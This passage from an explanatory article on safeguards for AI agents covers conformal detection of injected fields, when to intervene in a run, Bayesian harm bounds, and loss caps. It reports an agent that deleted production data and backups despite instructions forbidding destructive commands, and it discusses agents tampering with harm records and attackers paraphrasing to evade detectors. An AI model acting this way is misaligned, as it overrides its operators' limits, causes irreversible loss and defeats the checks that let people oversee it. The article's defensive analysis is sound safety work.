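Separate limits stopped all the attacks but also much of the useful work. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the overall limit was 10% while the limits for targets and credentials were 1% or 2%. A better comparison tuned several single-threshold methods, including some that gave risky fields more weight, to a 1% limit for targets. For at least some models, each of these methods either exceeded the limit, with up to 21.2% of targets wrong, or completed as few as 0.4% of tasks. With separate limits, at most 0.3% of targets were wrong and agents completed between 9.4% and 14.9% of tasks.

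Most of the robustness came from separating the roles. Rahman and colleagues applied the thresholds to eight new combinations of models and attacks without recalibrating. Both the conformal thresholds and simple fixed thresholds for each role met the 2% limit in every case. After recalibration on the new data, the conformal thresholds did better, meeting the limit in 97.5% of cases, compared with 89.4% for the simple ones.

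Attackers who avoided copying their text word for word were much harder to detect. After recalibration, the separate limits still held, but with the weakest detector the system blocked or changed 84% of harmless fields. The limit depends on how common attacks are, because it applies to all fields in a role, attacked or not. In the benchmarks, attacks affected about 85% to 94% of target fields. If they affected only 1% of fields in real use, a 1% limit would hold even if every attack succeeded. Rahman and colleagues therefore also describe a version calibrated only on attacked fields, whose guarantee doesn't depend on how common attacks are.

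Separate limits on error rates can be combined with the cost of each kind of error to bound the expected loss. Suppose a wrong account costs at most $1,000 and a wrong message at most $5, and their error rates are limited to 1% and 10%. If the costs add up, a call with one field of each kind has an expected loss of at most $10.50, of which $10 comes from the account. Lowering the limit for messages would therefore reduce this bound by at most $0.50.

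### When stepping in is worth it

Even a perfect estimate of the chance of failure doesn't tell an operator whether to interrupt a run. Lin and colleagues use a measure called the *intervention advantage*, which they credit to another 2026 paper. For an intervention i after the history hₜ, it is

Aᵢ(hₜ) = E[U | intervene, hₜ] − E[U | continue, hₜ],

where U is the utility of the outcome. If U leaves out the cost of intervening, the advantage has to exceed that cost.

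Suppose two runs each have a 10% chance of an error at the next step. In one, the agent may open the wrong file, which wastes $1 of computing time. In the other, it may email a confidential contract to the wrong person, which costs $1,000. Asking a person first costs $2 and always prevents the error. Asking about the file saves $0.10 on average, for a net loss of $1.90. Asking about the email saves $100 on average, for a net gain of $98. An operator who asks whenever the risk exceeds some percentage has to treat both runs the same way. With these costs, asking about the email is worthwhile even at a risk of 0.3%, while asking about the file never is, because it can save at most $1.

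The advantage also depends on timing. Once the agent has sent the email to the wrong person, the run has certainly failed, but stopping it no longer helps much. If the agent has opened the wrong file, it often makes sense to wait, because the agent may notice the mistake and open the right one.

Interventions can also do damage. *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026) tested using a language model as a critic that corrects an agent during its run. The critic consistently made agents worse when they already succeeded most of the time, sometimes much worse. It helped agents that mostly failed, but only by about one to three percentage points.

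A simple calculation explains the pattern. Suppose a critic interrupts every run, rescues 5% of the runs that would have failed and ruins 5% of those that would have succeeded. If the agent succeeds 30% of the time without the critic, its success rate rises by 0.7 × 5% − 0.3 × 5% = 2 points. If it succeeds 90% of the time, the rate falls by 4 points. In the paper, rescue and ruin rates estimated from a small pilot test correctly predicted whether interventions would help. These results concern corrections by a critic, whereas a request for confirmation just before an irreversible action disturbs the run less and can prevent a much larger loss.

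Intervention advantage is hard to estimate because an operator never sees the same run both with and without the intervention. To estimate it, developers can restart runs from the same point in a test environment or randomly choose when to intervene. Lin and colleagues note that the field has no standard estimators or benchmarks for intervention advantage yet.

### Bounding harm by weighing theories

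Conformal methods bound harm on average over cases. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) look for a bound that holds for each action in each situation. Their system uses many theories of how the world works, each of which assigns probabilities to the system's observations and to whether an action would cause harm. The system starts with a prior probability for each theory and updates it by Bayes' rule as data arrive.

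Suppose an agent wants to delete some storage, and the system has three theories about what the storage holds:

| Theory | Current probability | Chance that deleting causes harm |
|---|---|---|
| Test data only | 70% | 0.1% |
| Test data and some logs | 25% | 2% |
| Shared with production | 5% | 90% |

Averaging over the theories gives a 5.1% chance of harm, which is far too low if the third theory is true. Bengio and colleagues instead use the highest chance of harm among the theories that are still plausible as their bound. They rank the theories from most to least probable and keep a theory if its probability is at least a fraction κ of the total probability of all theories up to and including it. With κ = 4%, they keep all three theories and the bound is 90%, while raising κ to 10% excludes the third theory and lowers the bound to 2%.

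If κ is smaller than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the bound holds for every action at every time. The proof uses the same betting argument as anytime-valid monitoring. If the data come from the true theory, one divided by its current probability behaves like the wealth of a gambler who can't expect to profit. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the true theory's probability ever falls below δ times its prior is therefore at most δ. As long as it stays above that level, the true theory remains on the list, so the highest chance of harm on the list is at least the true chance.

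This argument doesn't require independent data, so it can apply to an agent whose actions change what it observes. For independent data, Bengio and colleagues prove a simpler bound that uses only the theory with the largest product of probability and chance of harm. This bound holds once the system has observed enough data, but the theorem gives no threshold.

Because of the impossibility result for conditional coverage, a useful bound for every situation needs assumptions about the data. Bengio and colleagues assume that the true theory is on the system's list and has a positive prior probability, which is a strong assumption for anything as complicated as a company's computer systems. They also assume that the system can compute the probabilities exactly.

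In the storage example, κ = 4% and δ = 5% would require the true theory to have had a prior probability above 80%. If its prior was only 1 in 1,000, κ would have to be below 0.005% to keep δ at 5%. Almost any theory that the data haven't clearly ruled out would then stay on the list, and one alarming theory is enough to block an action.

This overcaution appeared in the experiment. An agent chose among ten options up to 25 times and tried to earn high rewards, but a reward above a certain limit caused an explosion that ended the game. The rewards depended on a hidden list of ten zeros and ones, which gave 1,024 theories. With a very small κ, the safeguard rejected almost every action, so the agent caused few explosions but earned little reward. With κ close to 1, the safeguard rarely rejected anything and explosions were common. With values in between, it performed about as well as averaging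 over the theories.

One safeguard in the experiment used the true chance of harm and rejected every action for which it was above 10%, yet explosions were still frequent. If each action has a 10% risk, the chance of at least one explosion in 25 actions is 93%.

Bengio and colleagues list several open problems, including how to limit overcaution and how to turn an ordinary-language description of harm into something a system can compute. A neural network could estimate the probabilities quickly, but its errors might be dangerous, and an agent could learn to exploit them. The agent might also tamper with the records of harm. A theory about when harm occurs and a theory about when someone records it make the same predictions as long as the records are accurate, so the data can't be used to tell them apart. But both theories would usually stay on the safeguard's list, so if the true one counts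 tampering as harm, the safeguard could still block the first attempt.

### Lowering the maximum loss

Engineers often prefer the more direct solution of making large losses impossible. Calibration changes which actions an agent takes without asking, but not how much damage a wrong action does. An access key limited to the staging environment would have stopped the PocketOS agent from deleting production data, however confident it was. Backups the agent couldn't reach would have limited the damage. Notebookcheck stresses that the agent could run an irreversible command without user confirmation. TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) advises companies to limit agents' autonomy, contain failures and prepare for recovery.

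These limits have to be enforced outside the model. The PocketOS agent had instructions not to run destructive commands, and it ran one anyway. A payment system that rejects any purchase over $500 enforces the limit whether or not the agent follows instructions.

With a lower maximum loss, a statistical guarantee also requires far fewer calibration runs. To keep the average loss to $5 per run, conformal risk control needs 9,999 loss-free runs if a run can lose $50,000, but only 99 if it can lose $500. The cap must apply to the whole run, because an agent that makes 20 purchases of $500 can lose $10,000. Operators who run many copies of an agent also need a cap on the total loss across runs, because a single misunderstanding, such as a misread refund rule, could affect thousands of runs on the same day.

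Some safeguards lower the average damage but not the maximum. Suppose an agent has to correct 10,000 customer records. It changes 100 of them first, and a check then has a 90% chance of detecting a mistake. The average damage from a mistake falls to about 11% of the records, but if the check misses the mistake, the agent still corrupts all 10,000. Similarly, undoing mistakes from backups lowers the average loss if the backups usually work, but it doesn't lower the maximum if the backups can fail together with the data, as they did at PocketOS.

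A company can estimate how reliable such safeguards are by testing them. If it restores its data from backups in 59 independent tests without a failure, it can be 95% confident that restoring fails less than 5% of the time under the same conditions. But a test that deletes the data without using the agent's access key would not have revealed PocketOS's problem, because there the command that deleted the data also deleted the backups.

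Conformal prediction can also help set a spending cap. A low cap prevents large losses but blocks legitimate purchases, which a person then has to approve. With 99 past legitimate purchases from different runs, a developer can set the cap at the 95th smallest amount. If future legitimate purchases are exchangeable with these, at most 5% of them will exceed the cap. The operator can then compare the cost of those approvals with the largest loss the cap allows.

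Some losses have no practical cap. Nobody can reliably recall a confidential email after the wrong person has read it, and blocking all email would make many agents useless. Permissions can still limit which files the agent attaches and which addresses it uses. Within those limits, the operator has to rely on estimates of how often the agent picks the wrong recipient, and on a threshold that makes the agent ask before sending.
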